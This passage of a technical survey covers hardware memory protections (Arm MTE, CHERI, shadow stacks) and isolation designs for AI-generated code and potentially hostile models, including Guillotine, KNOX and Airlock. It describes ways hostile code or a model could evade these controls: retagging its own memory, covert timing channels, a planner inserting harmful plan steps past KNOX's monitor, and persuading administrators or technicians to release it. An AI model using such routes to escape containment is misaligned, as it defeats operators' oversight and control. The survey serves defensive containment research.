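The Linux kernel therefore lacks the check that stopped the FreeBSD exploit. Where Linux does use shadow stacks, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center found weaknesses in the surrounding software that still allowed some attacks. They helped the kernel's developers write fixes.

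### Memory tagging

Control-flow checks act only after an attacker has corrupted an address, whereas memory tagging can catch the faulty memory access itself. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. A pointer carries a tag in four of its upper bits. When a program requests memory, software called the allocator chooses a tag, sets it on the blocks and returns a pointer with the same tag. The processor compares the two tags on every access.

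The 64-byte array in the proof-carrying code example would occupy four 16-byte blocks. Suppose these blocks have the tag 9. The faulty loop writes a 65th byte, which falls in the next block. If that block's tag is 3, the tags differ and the processor raises an error. If the allocator chose the next block's tag at random, there would be a 1/16 (6.25%) chance that it was also 9, in which case the processor would miss the write.

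An allocator can always catch this overflow by giving neighbouring arrays different tags. There are only 16 tags, though, so many arrays that are further apart must share a tag. Tagging also cannot detect an error within a block. A 50-byte array takes up four blocks, so a program can write to the 14 unused bytes at the end undetected.

Tagging also helps with use-after-free bugs, in which a program returns memory to the allocator but keeps using the old pointer. The allocator changes the tag when it takes the memory back, so the old pointer no longer matches. After the allocator gives the memory to another part of the program, a random new tag has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the old pointer.

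Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, ran small test programs 200 times each. Tagging caught 89% of out-of-bounds accesses and 88% of uses after free. They attribute the misses to matching tags. Both rates are somewhat below the calculated ideal of 93.75%. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap in 200 runs, so the ideal figure probably overstates what this setup achieved.

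An attack that needs three independent accesses with random tags would succeed about once in 16³ = 4,096 attempts. If it needs only one, an attacker who can keep trying has about an even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts. On average, the attacker would fail 15 times before succeeding. Each failure normally crashes the program and leaves a record, so the protection depends partly on whether the operator investigates crashes or just restarts the program. *MTE as a microscope* (Avraham and Ke, 2026) reports that crashes caused by Apple's tagging have revealed kernel bugs that previously left no trace.

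The processor can check tags synchronously, which stops a bad access before it takes effect, or asynchronously, which only records the mismatch for the operating system to find later. Asynchronous checking is usually faster, but Apple rejected it because it lets an attack continue briefly.

### What tagging costs

Tags take up 4 bits for every 128 bits of data, or about 3% of memory, which would be 32 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* that Arm's reference design reserves this memory in advance, while the server-chip company Ampere stores tags in bits that normally help correct memory errors.

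Noh and colleagues also measured speed on phones, servers and a laptop, using SPEC, a standard collection of demanding programs. With synchronous checking, they found these increases in running time:

| Processor | SPEC edition | Average increase | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core | 2006 | 56% | 564% |
| Google Pixel 8, middle core | 2006 | 23% | 83% |
| Google Pixel 8, smallest core | 2006 | 14% | 32% |
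| AmpereOne server | 2006 | 10% | 43% |
| AmpereOne server | 2017 | 3% | 14% |
| Apple M5 laptop | 2017 | 2% | 12% |

The 2017 rows cover single-core tests only. The Apple and Pixel figures come from different editions, so the gap between them overstates Apple's advantage. Much of the slowdown seems avoidable with better engineering. The Pixel's fastest core made each write to memory wait for the previous write's tag check, which explains its worst result. Ampere confirmed a different fault in AmpereOne and told the researchers that it had fixed the fault in its next generation of chips.

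The Linux kernel caused one of the largest slowdowns by triggering needless checks on its own memory. Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, ran up to 40% slower on AmpereOne, even when it did not use tagging itself. A patch reduced this slowdown to under 5%, and the four server programs in the study then generally slowed by less than 13%.

Those results roughly agree with what Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured when they tested databases on an Ampere server. Tagging slowed Redis by 1% on average and LevelDB by 7%, and reduced MySQL's throughput by at most 6%. One DuckDB query took 55% longer, although the average for that database stayed within 5%. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025), apparently Ampere's own account, reports a performance loss of around 5% for data-centre programs.

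Apple began using tagging throughout its system software with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Its Memory Integrity Enforcement combines synchronous tagging with allocators that keep different types of data apart, and covers the kernel and more than 70 processes. Apple describes the effect on performance as minimal but gives no overall figure. It tags only smaller pieces of memory, since its allocators can protect large ones in other ways. Measurements by Noh and colleagues support this choice. When they stopped tagging pieces of 32 kilobytes or more on the M5, the slowdown in one multi-core test (not shown in the table) fell from 29% to 8%.

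Apple's security researchers tried to rebuild six earlier real attacks and could not make any work against the new protection, even after substituting new bugs. This is stronger evidence than a test of unmodified attacks, but Apple chose the attacks and judged the results. ironPeak's blog post *Pardon MIE?* (2026) reports that a team of three, with AI assistance, later defeated the protection on an M5 in five days.

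Google's recent Pixel phones also support tagging, but according to Apple, users must choose to turn it on. Most PCs and many servers use Intel or AMD processors, which have no equivalent yet. The two companies announced a shared design in October 2025, and in July 2026 Mhassni still expected the full specification later that year.

### CHERI capabilities

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces the tag with exact limits on each pointer. A 64-bit pointer becomes a 128-bit capability containing an address, the bounds of the memory it may access, and permissions such as read or write. The processor keeps one more bit, outside the program's reach, to record whether the capability is valid.

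Suppose that the 64-byte array starts at address 4096. The program's capability has a lower bound of 4096, an upper bound of 4160 and permission to read and write. The processor allows an access to n bytes at address a only if the capability is valid, has the right permission and satisfies

4096 ≤ a and a + n ≤ 4160.

Three attempts to use this capability would have these results:

1. The program writes one byte at 4159, the last address in the array. Since 4159 + 1 = 4160, the processor allows it.
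2. The faulty loop tries to write a byte at 4160. Since 4160 + 1 = 4161, the processor raises an error before the write takes place.
3. The program tries to forge a capability with an upper bound of 8192. If it writes ordinary numbers over the stored capability, the processor clears the validity bit. If it uses CHERI's own instructions to raise the bound, the result is also invalid. Either way, the processor refuses the next access.

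The program can narrow the bounds, for example to give another function access to only the first 16 bytes. It cannot widen the narrowed capability again, though it can keep a copy of the original. For large pieces of memory, the 128-bit format has to round some bounds, so allocators add unused space to keep neighbouring data out of reach.

CHERI can also seal a capability so that nobody can alter it before using it in an approved way. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how sealed function capabilities let a caller enter a function only at its start. This gives CHERI some control over jumps as well as memory.

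The processor enforces the bounds that software sets, even if they are too wide. When Meignan--Masson and colleagues adapted the SQLite database, they let its allocator return capabilities that also covered the allocator's own records, to avoid changing more code. A bug in SQLite could therefore still corrupt those records without causing an error.

Bounds alone do not prevent a use after free, because the old capability still covers the same addresses. CHERI systems can deal with this by quarantining freed memory until they have searched the program's memory for capabilities that point to it and invalidated them. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI, does this for ordinary programs but not for its own kernel. Li and colleagues doubt it would be fast enough there, because a kernel allocates and frees memory so often.

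### The proof behind CHERI

Slides from the University of Cambridge (2022), where much of CHERI was developed, list formal modelling and proof of the instruction set as part of the project's work. Researchers have completed a machine-checked proof for Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor. The proof covers every possible sequence of instructions, including the forgery in the example.

The theorem starts with the capabilities in a program's registers, then adds any capabilities those let it load from memory, any that the new ones let it load, and so on. Until the program passes control to other software by an approved route, no instructions it executes can give it memory access beyond what these capabilities already permit.

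Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the proof is about one fixed instruction set and does not have to decide what any particular program will do. It therefore covers malicious programs as well as harmless ones. Like any proof about a processor, it applies only to the documented design, and it does not show that the operating system gives each program the right capabilities.

### What CHERI costs

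The main overhead comes from doubling the size of pointers. Suppose each item in a list holds an 8-byte number and a pointer to the next item. With ordinary pointers, an item takes 16 bytes, so four fit in a 64-byte cache line, the unit in which the processor fetches memory. A capability takes 16 bytes and must start at a multiple of 16 bytes, so each item takes 32 bytes and only two fit. CTSRD-CHERI's *Essential overheads*, by CHERI's designers, also identifies wider pointers as the main source of overhead.

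Programs with few pointers slow down much less. *Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) tested 20 programs on Morello and found running times from almost unchanged to 1.65 times as long. In the database tests, CHERI slowed LevelDB by an average of 53% and Redis by 5%, and had no clear effect on SQLite. Memory use rose by at most 66%.

Morello is a prototype based on an existing Arm design, and Arm did not fully adapt its circuits to larger pointers. *Initial measured performance results on Morello and ABI variations*, written by Morello's designers, reports an average slowdown of 14.97% on SPEC programs from 2006, in a setup that avoids one of the prototype's known weaknesses. With improved circuits, the slowdown fell to 7.40%. Both figures come from reprogrammable test chips, so a finished product might perform differently.

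Better compilers could reduce the slowdown further. In *CHERI performance improvement update*, a presentation for the chip designer Codasip, Shaw (2026) traces part of one small program's slowdown to an extra memory access each time it looks up a table. Codasip was working on a compiler change for such cases.

Protection against use after free adds further overhead, and two research groups have proposed ways to reduce it. *PICASSO* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 5%, compared with 11% for the existing method. *CHERI-D* (2026) reports 1.6% for its own design, 5.8% for PICASSO and 13.3% for the existing method. Each group tested its own design on a test chip and found it the fastest, though in the CHERI-D results one program ran more slowly under both new designs than under the existing method.

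Developers also have to adapt their software. Li and colleagues report that converting the FreeBSD kernel took seven months, and that drivers often needed changes to only a couple of lines. SQLite, a program of about 404,000 lines, needed 35 new lines. Meignan--Masson and colleagues could not convert MySQL because it depends on OpenSSL, an encryption library that had no suitable version for CHERI.

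Operators cannot yet choose CHERI for an ordinary server. In October 2026, Meignan--Masson and colleagues described it as available only on research hardware. One example is Morello, which Arm delivered in 2021. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes another version, CHERIoT, which Microsoft developed for microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and sensors. It shows that CHERI can work on very small chips, but it cannot replace the main processor in a computer that runs coding agents.

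### How many past flaws the checks would have stopped

Researchers estimate coverage by going through known flaws and judging whether a check would have blocked each one. The estimates for CHERI depend heavily on whether it includes protection against use after free:

| Flaws examined | Blocked without use-after-free protection | Blocked with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to Microsoft in 2019 | About 43% | Almost 70% | Microsoft |
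| 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels | 35% | 61% | Li and colleagues |
| Linux driver flaws from an earlier study | 38% | 70% | Li and colleagues |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) and assumes that CHERI works alongside other defences. That post describes the sample as vulnerabilities submitted to Microsoft, but the original study, Microsoft's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020), describes it as the memory-safety vulnerabilities Microsoft received. If the study's description is right, the figures overstate the effect on flaws of all kinds. Microsoft has said that about 70% of its flaws concern memory safety, so 43% of those would be about 30% of all its flaws.

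Grisenthwaite (2022) of Arm explains in slides that Microsoft counted a flaw as blocked if CHERI would have removed the need for a security update. This is a reasonable measure of how much urgent repair work CHERI would save, but a blocked attack can still crash the program.

The kernel study is more relevant to containing generated code, because a program trying to escape from a container attacks the host's kernel. CheriBSD's kernel lacks protection against use after free, so 35% is the better estimate of the share of flaws CHERI could block there now. Even at 61%, about 171 of the 439 flaws would remain. Many of these are logic errors, such as granting a request that the kernel should have refused. Li and colleagues note that CHERI does block the most severe types, which let an attacker read or write the kernel's memory.

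They also compared CHERI with Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Rust would have prevented 84% of the driver flaws, but developers would have to rewrite the drivers in it. Tagging can catch many of the same errors as CHERI, but it isn't certain to. In tests by Meignan--Masson and colleagues, CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access, including those on the stack, which their tagging setup did not protect.

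Memory errors also matter more in some programs than in others. Meignan--Masson and colleagues used a language model to classify 87,934 reports about databases and attributed 7.8% to memory safety. They warn that nobody checked the model's labels against known answers. Most of the reports described ordinary faults, not security holes, so the figure does not contradict Microsoft's 70%. It does show that a program can fail in many other ways even when all its memory accesses are valid.

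All these percentages describe past flaws, and a hostile model searching for new ones would concentrate on the kinds that the checks miss.

### Which checks bind a hostile program

An honest program has no reason to interfere with its own protection. A hostile one may, and many of the settings are within its control. The table assumes that the program consists of machine instructions and runs in user mode:

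| Check | What a hostile program can do |
|---|---|
| Write-or-execute pages | Ask the kernel to make its own new code executable |
| Signed-code lock on iPhones | Nothing with unsigned machine code, but it can still misuse approved code |
| Shadow stack and landing pads | Do harm through ordinary calls and returns, with landing pads wherever it wants them |
| Pointer authentication | Have the processor sign the pointers it chooses |
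| Memory tagging | Read and change its own tags, or leave checking off |
| CHERI | Use the capabilities it holds, but not widen them |

Tagging is the clearest example. Meignan--Masson and colleagues describe how a program turns on checking with a system call, then uses ordinary instructions to read and set tags. Memory allocators need those instructions, but a hostile program can use them to give all its memory the same tag, so its own accesses always match.

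Other software can prevent this by restricting which instructions the hostile code may use. The Firefox browser runs its parser for XML, a format for structured documents, in an enclosure where a compiler has added a check to every pointer. Those checks also prevent the parser from using tagged pointers. Noh and colleagues show that the browser could then tag finished data to stop the parser from changing it. Without the compiler's checks, the parser could get around the tags. Tagging would avoid the need to copy the data for safety, which had made parsing 10% slower.

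CHERI is different because the processor prevents a program from widening its access. If an operator gives a generated function only the capability for the 64-byte array, the function cannot read an encryption key elsewhere in the same process, whatever instructions it contains. Page tables cannot provide this protection, because their permissions apply to the whole process. But the operator has to set up this restriction, because a hostile program that starts as an ordinary process receives capabilities for all of that process's memory.

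CHERI also leaves file permissions to the kernel, so a manipulated agent can still delete any folder its user can delete. Such a deletion can comply with every rule in the table, and so can a harmful Python script.

Hostile code in the kernel is harder to restrict. Li and colleagues note that Morello has a privileged instruction for creating valid capabilities, so a hostile driver could escape its limits unless something more privileged than the kernel blocked that instruction. Apple's page-table monitor addresses part of this problem by protecting the page tables and stored tags even after an attacker has taken over the kernel.

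For most generated code, these checks are therefore useful in practice because they strengthen the boundary around it. A program in user mode can change its own tags but not the kernel's, and it cannot edit the kernel's shadow stack. If it attacks the kernel through a faulty system call, the checks serve their intended purpose of defending a trusted program, in this case the kernel. An operator who runs untrusted code would gain more from turning the checks on in the host's kernel and hypervisor than in the untrusted program.

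The checks also catch accidental bugs, and nobody has to decide whether a bug was deliberate. If a model writes a C program with the faulty loop, tagging will usually stop the loop at the 65th byte, and CHERI always will.

### Trust in the chip

Every hardware-enforced check depends on the chip behaving as documented. *Arm Morello Programme* (Watson, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) lists Morello's known limitations alongside its security goals, so users at least know what the designers do not claim. Few manufacturers publish enough of a commercial processor's design for outsiders to confirm such a list.

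A chip can follow its instruction set exactly and still leak secrets through timing. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. They discard the results of a wrong guess, but the discarded work can affect how long later operations take. Apple acknowledges that its original version of pointer authentication leaked information in this way. It says it designed its tagging circuits so that tags cannot influence the guesses, and it cites research that found such a leak in Google's Pixel phones. An attacker who learns a tag this way no longer has to guess it at odds of 1 in 16. CHERI does not depend on secret values, although timing leaks could still reveal a program's data.

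The manufacturer, or a supplier of part of the design, could also tamper with the processor. *Jinn* (Dharsee and Criswell, 2023) showed that changes to a processor's general-purpose circuits can defeat software's safety checks, so inspecting only the security circuits is not enough.

Owners usually cannot repair a faulty circuit. Ampere fixed the tagging slowdown in its next generation of chips, but customers with the current generation have to accept the slowdown or work around it in software. A security flaw in the same circuits could remain for as long as the machine is in use.

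## Designs that isolate generated code and check its effects

Memory tagging and shadow stacks make flaws in a hypervisor harder to exploit, but they don't limit how much of the machine untrusted code can reach. The usual boundary for untrusted code is a virtual machine. Prasakis reports that major commercial services for running agents' code, such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox, use Firecracker microVMs. Newer designs move generated code further from the software that controls it, or let the code propose actions that only a trusted program can carry out.

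### How the processor confines a guest

A guest, meaning all the software inside a virtual machine, runs most of its instructions directly on the processor. When an instruction would affect the real machine, such as by changing a device's settings, the processor stops the guest and passes control to the hypervisor, a switch called a VM exit. The hypervisor identifies the attempted operation, emulates or blocks it, and then lets the guest continue.

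Ordinary memory accesses rarely need an exit, because the processor checks them against two sets of page tables. Suppose a program in the guest reads an address that the guest's tables map to page 7. If the hypervisor's tables map the guest's page 7 to page 90,210 of real memory, the processor reads from there. A hostile guest kernel can edit its own tables to point to any page, such as page 5,000,000. But if the hypervisor gave the guest only 1,000,000 pages, the hypervisor's tables have no entry for page 5,000,000, and the processor exits to the hypervisor instead of completing the read.

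The second set of tables makes a lookup longer. The guest's four levels of tables sit at guest addresses, so the processor needs four memory reads in the hypervisor's tables to locate each one and a fifth to read its entry. Translating the final address takes another four reads, for a total of 4 × 5 + 4 = 24 in the worst case, compared with 4 without virtualisation. Processors keep recent translations in a small cache, so most accesses avoid the delay.

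The IOMMU does a similar job for devices. It uses each device's identifying number to select a set of tables, then uses those tables to translate the memory address in the device's request. If the tables have no entry for the address, the IOMMU blocks the request. A hypervisor can therefore give a guest direct control of a real network card. If the guest tells the card to write outside the guest's own memory, the IOMMU blocks the write because the card's tables cover only that memory.

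The IOMMU checks which memory a device reads and writes, but not what the device does with the data. If the guest's memory contains an access key, the IOMMU will let the network card read the key and send it to a stranger.

### What the guest still shares with the host

Every VM exit runs hypervisor code on input that the guest chose. A mistake in that code can let the guest act with the hypervisor's authority. The page tables would not prevent this, because the hypervisor maintains them.

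Emulated devices add more code of this kind. Most guests reach their disk and network through virtio, a standard protocol between a driver in the guest and a program that usually runs on the host. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how a request travels:

1. The guest's driver writes the request into memory that both sides can access.
2. The driver adds the address and length of that memory to a shared queue and signals the host.
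3. The host's program finds the request, does the work, writes any reply into memory that the guest set aside for it, and signals the guest.

A hostile guest controls the contents of the queue, including the lengths and addresses, so the host's program has to check every one.

The guest and host also share parts of the processor that no instruction refers to. A cache keeps copies of recently used data so that the processor can read them again quickly. If a hypervisor and a guest use the same cache, the hypervisor's work changes how long the guest's reads take, and the guest may be able to use this timing as a side channel to infer something about that work. The processor's records of recent address translations and its predictions about which way a program will branch can leak information similarly.

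In a covert channel, unlike a side channel, the sender cooperates. A guest that holds a secret might vary its use of a shared cache so that a colluding program elsewhere on the machine can read the pattern. *Time Protection* (2018) treats covert channels as impossible to prevent between virtual machines that can already communicate with the outside world, and concentrates on side channels. It is right that a guest with an internet connection hardly needs a covert channel, but an operator who has cut off that connection to contain hostile code has to worry about both kinds of channel.

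Much of the internal state that leaks belongs to a single core, one of the processing units on a chip. *Sharing is leaking* (Castes and Baumann, 2024) reviewed more than 30 flaws, disclosed since 2018, that broke isolation on mainstream processors. Only one leaked between cores seriously enough for the manufacturer to issue an advisory. Another worked across a network, but at fewer than 10 bits an hour in a cloud setting, so leaking a 256-bit key would take more than a day.

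Their remedy, core gapping, prevents code from parties who distrust each other from ever running on the same core. Each virtual machine gets its own cores and calls the hypervisor by sending a message to a core that the hypervisor uses. Castes and Baumann built this for Arm processors by changing only software. They report performance competitive with ordinary virtual machines, and some compute-heavy programs ran faster because nothing else disturbed their caches.

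Core gapping leaves the last-level cache, the memory controller and the connections between cores shared. Castes and Baumann recommend dividing the last-level cache between users, which some processors can do. Operators also can no longer run more virtual machines than they have cores to serve them. This would be a significant loss for private data centres, which often depend on the practice, but less so for public clouds, which mostly sell guaranteed cores already.

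### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes separating more of the machine to contain a powerful AI model that may study the hypervisor to escape from it. A conventional processor helps such a model because the hypervisor leaves traces of its work in circuits that the model also uses.

In their design, one set of cores runs the model's software and another runs the hypervisor. Each set has its own caches and main memory. No wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the processor doesn't need a second set of page tables to keep the model out. The hypervisor's cores have private connections in the other direction. Through these, the hypervisor can:

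- pause a model core, read and change its registers, and step through its program one instruction at a time
- read and write the memory of paused cores
- stop a core when it reaches a chosen instruction or memory location
- erase a core's internal state, in case the model has hidden information there for itself to find later
- switch a core off

The hypervisor also locks the model's memory map. After it loads the model's software, the circuits that handle page tables record where the executable region begins and ends. They then reject any change that would make a page outside that region executable or let the model read or overwrite the code inside it. Mickens and colleagues intend this to stop a model from improving itself by adding new code. They consider it cheap to build because Apple's chips already have a similar mechanism for their kernels.

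The lock would stop a model from running machine instructions it had just written. It would not stop the model from running scripts unless the operator also left out interpreters, which would make the system much less useful as a coding agent.

Model cores cannot contact devices directly, including the accelerators that do most of the model's arithmetic. To use a device, the model's software writes a request into a small area of memory shared with the hypervisor cores, then interrupts one of those cores. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself, puts the result in the shared memory and interrupts the model core. A circuit limits how often model cores can interrupt the hypervisor, so they cannot overwhelm it. The design rules out giving the model direct control of a network card, even behind an IOMMU, because the hypervisor must be able to inspect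 all the traffic.

Before an operator loads a model, the control terminal requires attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the chip and the hypervisor running on it. This prevents anyone from loading the model onto an ordinary machine by mistake or through deceit. Mickens and colleagues also want tamper-evident enclosures and regular inspections, partly because a model might persuade a technician to attach new equipment. When the hypervisor connects to another computer, it presents a security certificate that identifies it as hosting a potentially dangerous model. Guillotine systems refuse connections from one another so that models cannot work together to improve themselves.

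If something goes wrong, the operators can move the system through six isolation levels:

| Level | What it does | How to return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Allows inputs and outputs under the usual checks | Already normal |
| Probation | Restricts inputs or outputs, or records more of them | Lift the restrictions |
| Severed | Cuts off all devices but keeps the model's cores on for examination | Restore access |
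| Offline | Switches off all cores and disconnects power and network cables | Reconnect and restart |
| Decapitation | Damages the cables | Replace them by hand |
| Immolation | Destroys the machines and their supporting equipment, for example by fire or flood | Rebuild |

Seven administrators control the level. Three of them can make it stricter, but five must agree to relax it. The hypervisor can also make the level stricter by itself, but cannot relax it. The hypervisor and the control terminal exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

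The voting rule makes a wrongful release less likely than a needless shutdown. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of winning over each administrator, independently of the others. Its chance of winning over at least five, enough for a wrongful release, is about 0.018%, or 1 in 5,700. Its chance of winning over at least three, enough to force a needless shutdown, is about 2.6%. In practice, an argument that convinced one administrator might convince several, so the real chance of a wrongful release would be higher.

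The design's largest assumption is that someone can build a detector of misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues place the detector inside the trusted base but treat it as a black box that another field will supply. They suggest some candidates, such as monitoring a model's internal activity while it runs and filtering its inputs and outputs, and accept that the best choice depends on the model. Somebody also has to define a "reasonable" device request. A detector that examined a million requests a day and wrongly flagged only 0.001% of them would still raise ten false alarms a day, each of which might take the service down.

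Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* raises two further objections, both sound, although Edera sells its own hypervisor and so has an interest in the comparison. The first is that accelerators exchange huge amounts of data with main memory, so sending every request through a hypervisor core could slow them badly. The second is that a perfectly isolated model could still do harm through the channels it is allowed to use, for example by writing a persuasive email. Edera also finds the talk of burning buildings closer to science fiction than engineering. Destroying a data centre does achieve little if a copy of the model is running elsewhere, but cutting power and cables is an ordinary precaution in other dangerous industries.

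Nobody has built Guillotine. Mickens and colleagues call their discussion speculative, and the design would need new chips, a formally verified hypervisor, and laws that force companies to use both. The core-gapping prototype shows that running the hypervisor and the guest on separate cores, as Guillotine would, can work at an acceptable speed on existing chip designs. It doesn't test Guillotine's separate memory, locked map or detector.

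### KNOX and the untrusted hypervisor

A hypervisor that can read everything in the guest is useful to an operator who fears the model, but a danger to a company that rents somebody else's computers. Processor manufacturers therefore offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host and hypervisor, usually by encrypting it. The hypervisor can no longer read the contents, but it still starts the machine and, as Zhou, Shan and colleagues point out in *Core slicing*, still controls the allocation of its cores and memory.

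*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses this protection in a sandbox where regulators could examine an AI agent before its release. The agent's software runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, and its model runs on an NVIDIA accelerator with similar protection. This lets the developer keep the model's weights secret while regulators check for themselves what the agent did.

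KNOX divides the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside, and lists in order the tool calls the task should need. From this list, KNOX produces a policy that also sets out the applicable laws, the permitted system calls and file locations, and the conditions for stopping. An executor then does the task. Before each tool call, a monitor compares the call's name and arguments with the next entry on the list and blocks the call if they differ. For example, if text on a web page causes the executor to try to send an extra email, the monitor blocks it because it isn't on the list.

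KNOX also keeps a record that outsiders can check. It computes a value for each entry from a fingerprint of the entry's contents, its position and the previous value:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ nᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the fingerprint of entry i, nᵢ is its position, ‖ joins the three items end to end, and H is the function that makes fingerprints. Changing or removing an entry changes every value after it. The processor signs a statement that includes the last value, so a regulator can recompute the chain and detect tampering.

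In tests with three executor models, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every one that matched. This result was almost guaranteed, because the monitor only has to compare fingerprints. The tools were stand-ins that returned placeholder answers, so the tests give little evidence of how often real work departs from a plan for good reasons. The monitor would block an agent that finds a file missing and sensibly tries another. Duddu and colleagues accept this limitation because they want evidence about the agent more than finished work.

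A tool can also make its own system calls, which the monitor doesn't see. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the forbidden actions. Adding limits that the guest's kernel enforces on system calls and file access stopped all of them. Judging whether a disclosure of personal data was lawful was harder, because KNOX uses a language model for this. Depending on the executor, that model blocked 82% to 100% of the unlawful disclosures and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones.

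KNOX and Guillotine trust nearly opposite things. Guillotine relies on the hypervisor to contain a model that may be hostile. In KNOX, Duddu and colleagues distrust the hypervisor but assume that an attacker can tamper only with outside material, such as web pages, and they take both models from public sources they trust. If the planner were hostile, it could write a harmful step into the plan. The monitor would approve that step, and the signed record would still prove that the agent had followed its policy.

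The monitor also runs in the same virtual machine as the executor. Code that took over that machine's kernel could switch off the limits on system calls and tamper with the monitor. The hypervisor couldn't intervene because it can't see inside the virtual machine. KNOX's attestation also doesn't directly confirm that the limits were in place, and Duddu and colleagues leave this gap for later work.

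Customers of an AI service cannot impose a design like this themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies and found no hardware protection against a service's provider that customers could adopt without the provider's cooperation. A law that requires regulatory testing might push providers to adopt KNOX.

### A guard in a separate virtual machine

Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to protect a supervisor from the agent it oversees by running the two in separate confidential virtual machines. They assume that the agent may take complete control of its own virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host may be helping it.

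The agent's machine has no disk or network card. Its only external devices are a virtual file system and a virtual connection, and the supervisor's machine operates both. The two machines exchange data through memory that trusted firmware hides from the host. When the agent tries to open a web connection, for example, its request goes to the supervisor, which checks the destination against the user's policy and opens the connection itself. The agent holds only fake passwords and access keys. The supervisor replaces them with the real ones when it forwards a request to an approved address, so an agent that found another way onto the network would have no working credentials.

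The supervisor also sends its log to an outside service that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. The supervisor delays each new encrypted web connection until the service has confirmed the connection's log entry. If an attacker later took over the supervisor too, the log up to that point would survive, except for the last few seconds of file accesses and minor network requests.

Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code to existing software, some of which runs outside the trusted base. But the trusted base includes the entire Linux kernel on the supervisor's machine, which is far larger. The agent can send that kernel only two kinds of message, so the boundary is stronger than that of an ordinary sandbox. A mistake in handling either kind could still let the agent cross the boundary.

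An agent working with a hostile host could still leak data. The agent's machine exits to the host when it touches certain emulated device settings, and the agent could encode data in the values or timing of those exits. Abdollahi and colleagues reduce such channels but do not claim to remove them. They also treat misuse of services that the policy allows as out of scope. If the user lets an agent write to a company's code repository, Airlock will record a harmful change but not block it.

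### Letting generated code plan but not act

Airlock's supervisor checks whether a policy permits an action. For device drivers that a model writes and rewrites for each machine, Hu and colleagues propose a stricter guard that checks whether the action is the one somebody requested. They argue that proofs are not enough for such drivers, and would instead remove the drivers' ability to act.

The generated driver becomes a planner. It cannot access the kernel or the device, or use direct memory access, and it can communicate only with a mediator, a fixed program written by people. Only the mediator can operate the device. It holds a specification of which commands would be a correct response to each kind of request.

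Hu and colleagues illustrate the design with a disk. The kernel asks to write eight blocks of data from a memory buffer, B, starting at block 100. A disk accepts commands through a queue with numbered slots, and the driver's job here is to choose a slot. The request proceeds as follows:

1. The mediator keeps the kernel's request and passes it to the driver.
2. The driver asks which slots are free. The mediator answers and issues a token, a value that the driver cannot forge. The token is tied to this request and this view of the queue, and it expires.
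3. The driver proposes a complete command and returns the token.
4. The mediator checks that the token is current and uses it up, whatever it decides next. It then compares the proposal with its own copy of the request.
5. If everything agrees, the mediator sends the command to the disk, reads the result from the disk itself, records it and reports to the kernel.

Suppose that the driver proposes writing to block 200. The disk would overwrite whatever was there, and no later correction to the driver would bring it back. The mediator's comparison looks like this:

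| Part of the command | Kernel's request | Driver's proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Write | Write | Agrees |
| First block | 100 | 200 | Differs |
| Number of blocks | 8 | 8 | Agrees |
| Source of the data | Buffer B | Buffer B | Agrees |
| Queue slot | Any free slot | A free slot | Allowed |

The mediator rejects the command, so nothing reaches the disk. An IOMMU would have allowed it, because an IOMMU checks only memory addresses, not block numbers, and the disk is supposed to read buffer B. A monitor that checked the command against the disk's rules but not against the kernel's request would also have allowed it, since block 200 exists and drivers may write to it. Tests before installation could also miss the error if the driver were written to make it only under rare conditions.

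The token stops the driver from turning one request into two writes. After the mediator has used it up, the driver can get another only for a request that is still waiting. The mediator also ignores any result the driver reports. The specification lists three possible results of a write: success, an error that leaves the disk unchanged, or a partial write of a stated length. The disk reports which one occurred.

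This partly solves the problem that a harmful action and a legitimate one can look identical. The mediator can distinguish them by checking the action against the kernel's request, but it has no information beyond that request. If a manipulated agent instructs the kernel to overwrite a user's only copy of a file, the kernel will issue a genuine request, the driver will propose the correct command, and the mediator will carry it out.

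### Six conditions for mediation

A mediator can work only if it can understand each action from what it sees. Hu and colleagues set out six conditions. The first three depend on the kind of action that crosses the boundary. They compare a driver's disk commands, which meet all three, with a file system's writes to individual blocks, which meet none:

| Condition | Disk command from a driver | Block write from a file system |
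|---|---|---|
| Legibility: one action reveals which operation it belongs to | The command states that it is a write | The same write could belong to creating, deleting or renaming a folder, or could be damage |
| Observable inputs: the mediator sees everything the rule depends on | The mediator knows which buffer the caller may use | The write no longer carries the identity of the user who asked |
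| Correlatability: actions group into operations in a known order | One request produces one command | Writes from several operations mix together without labels |

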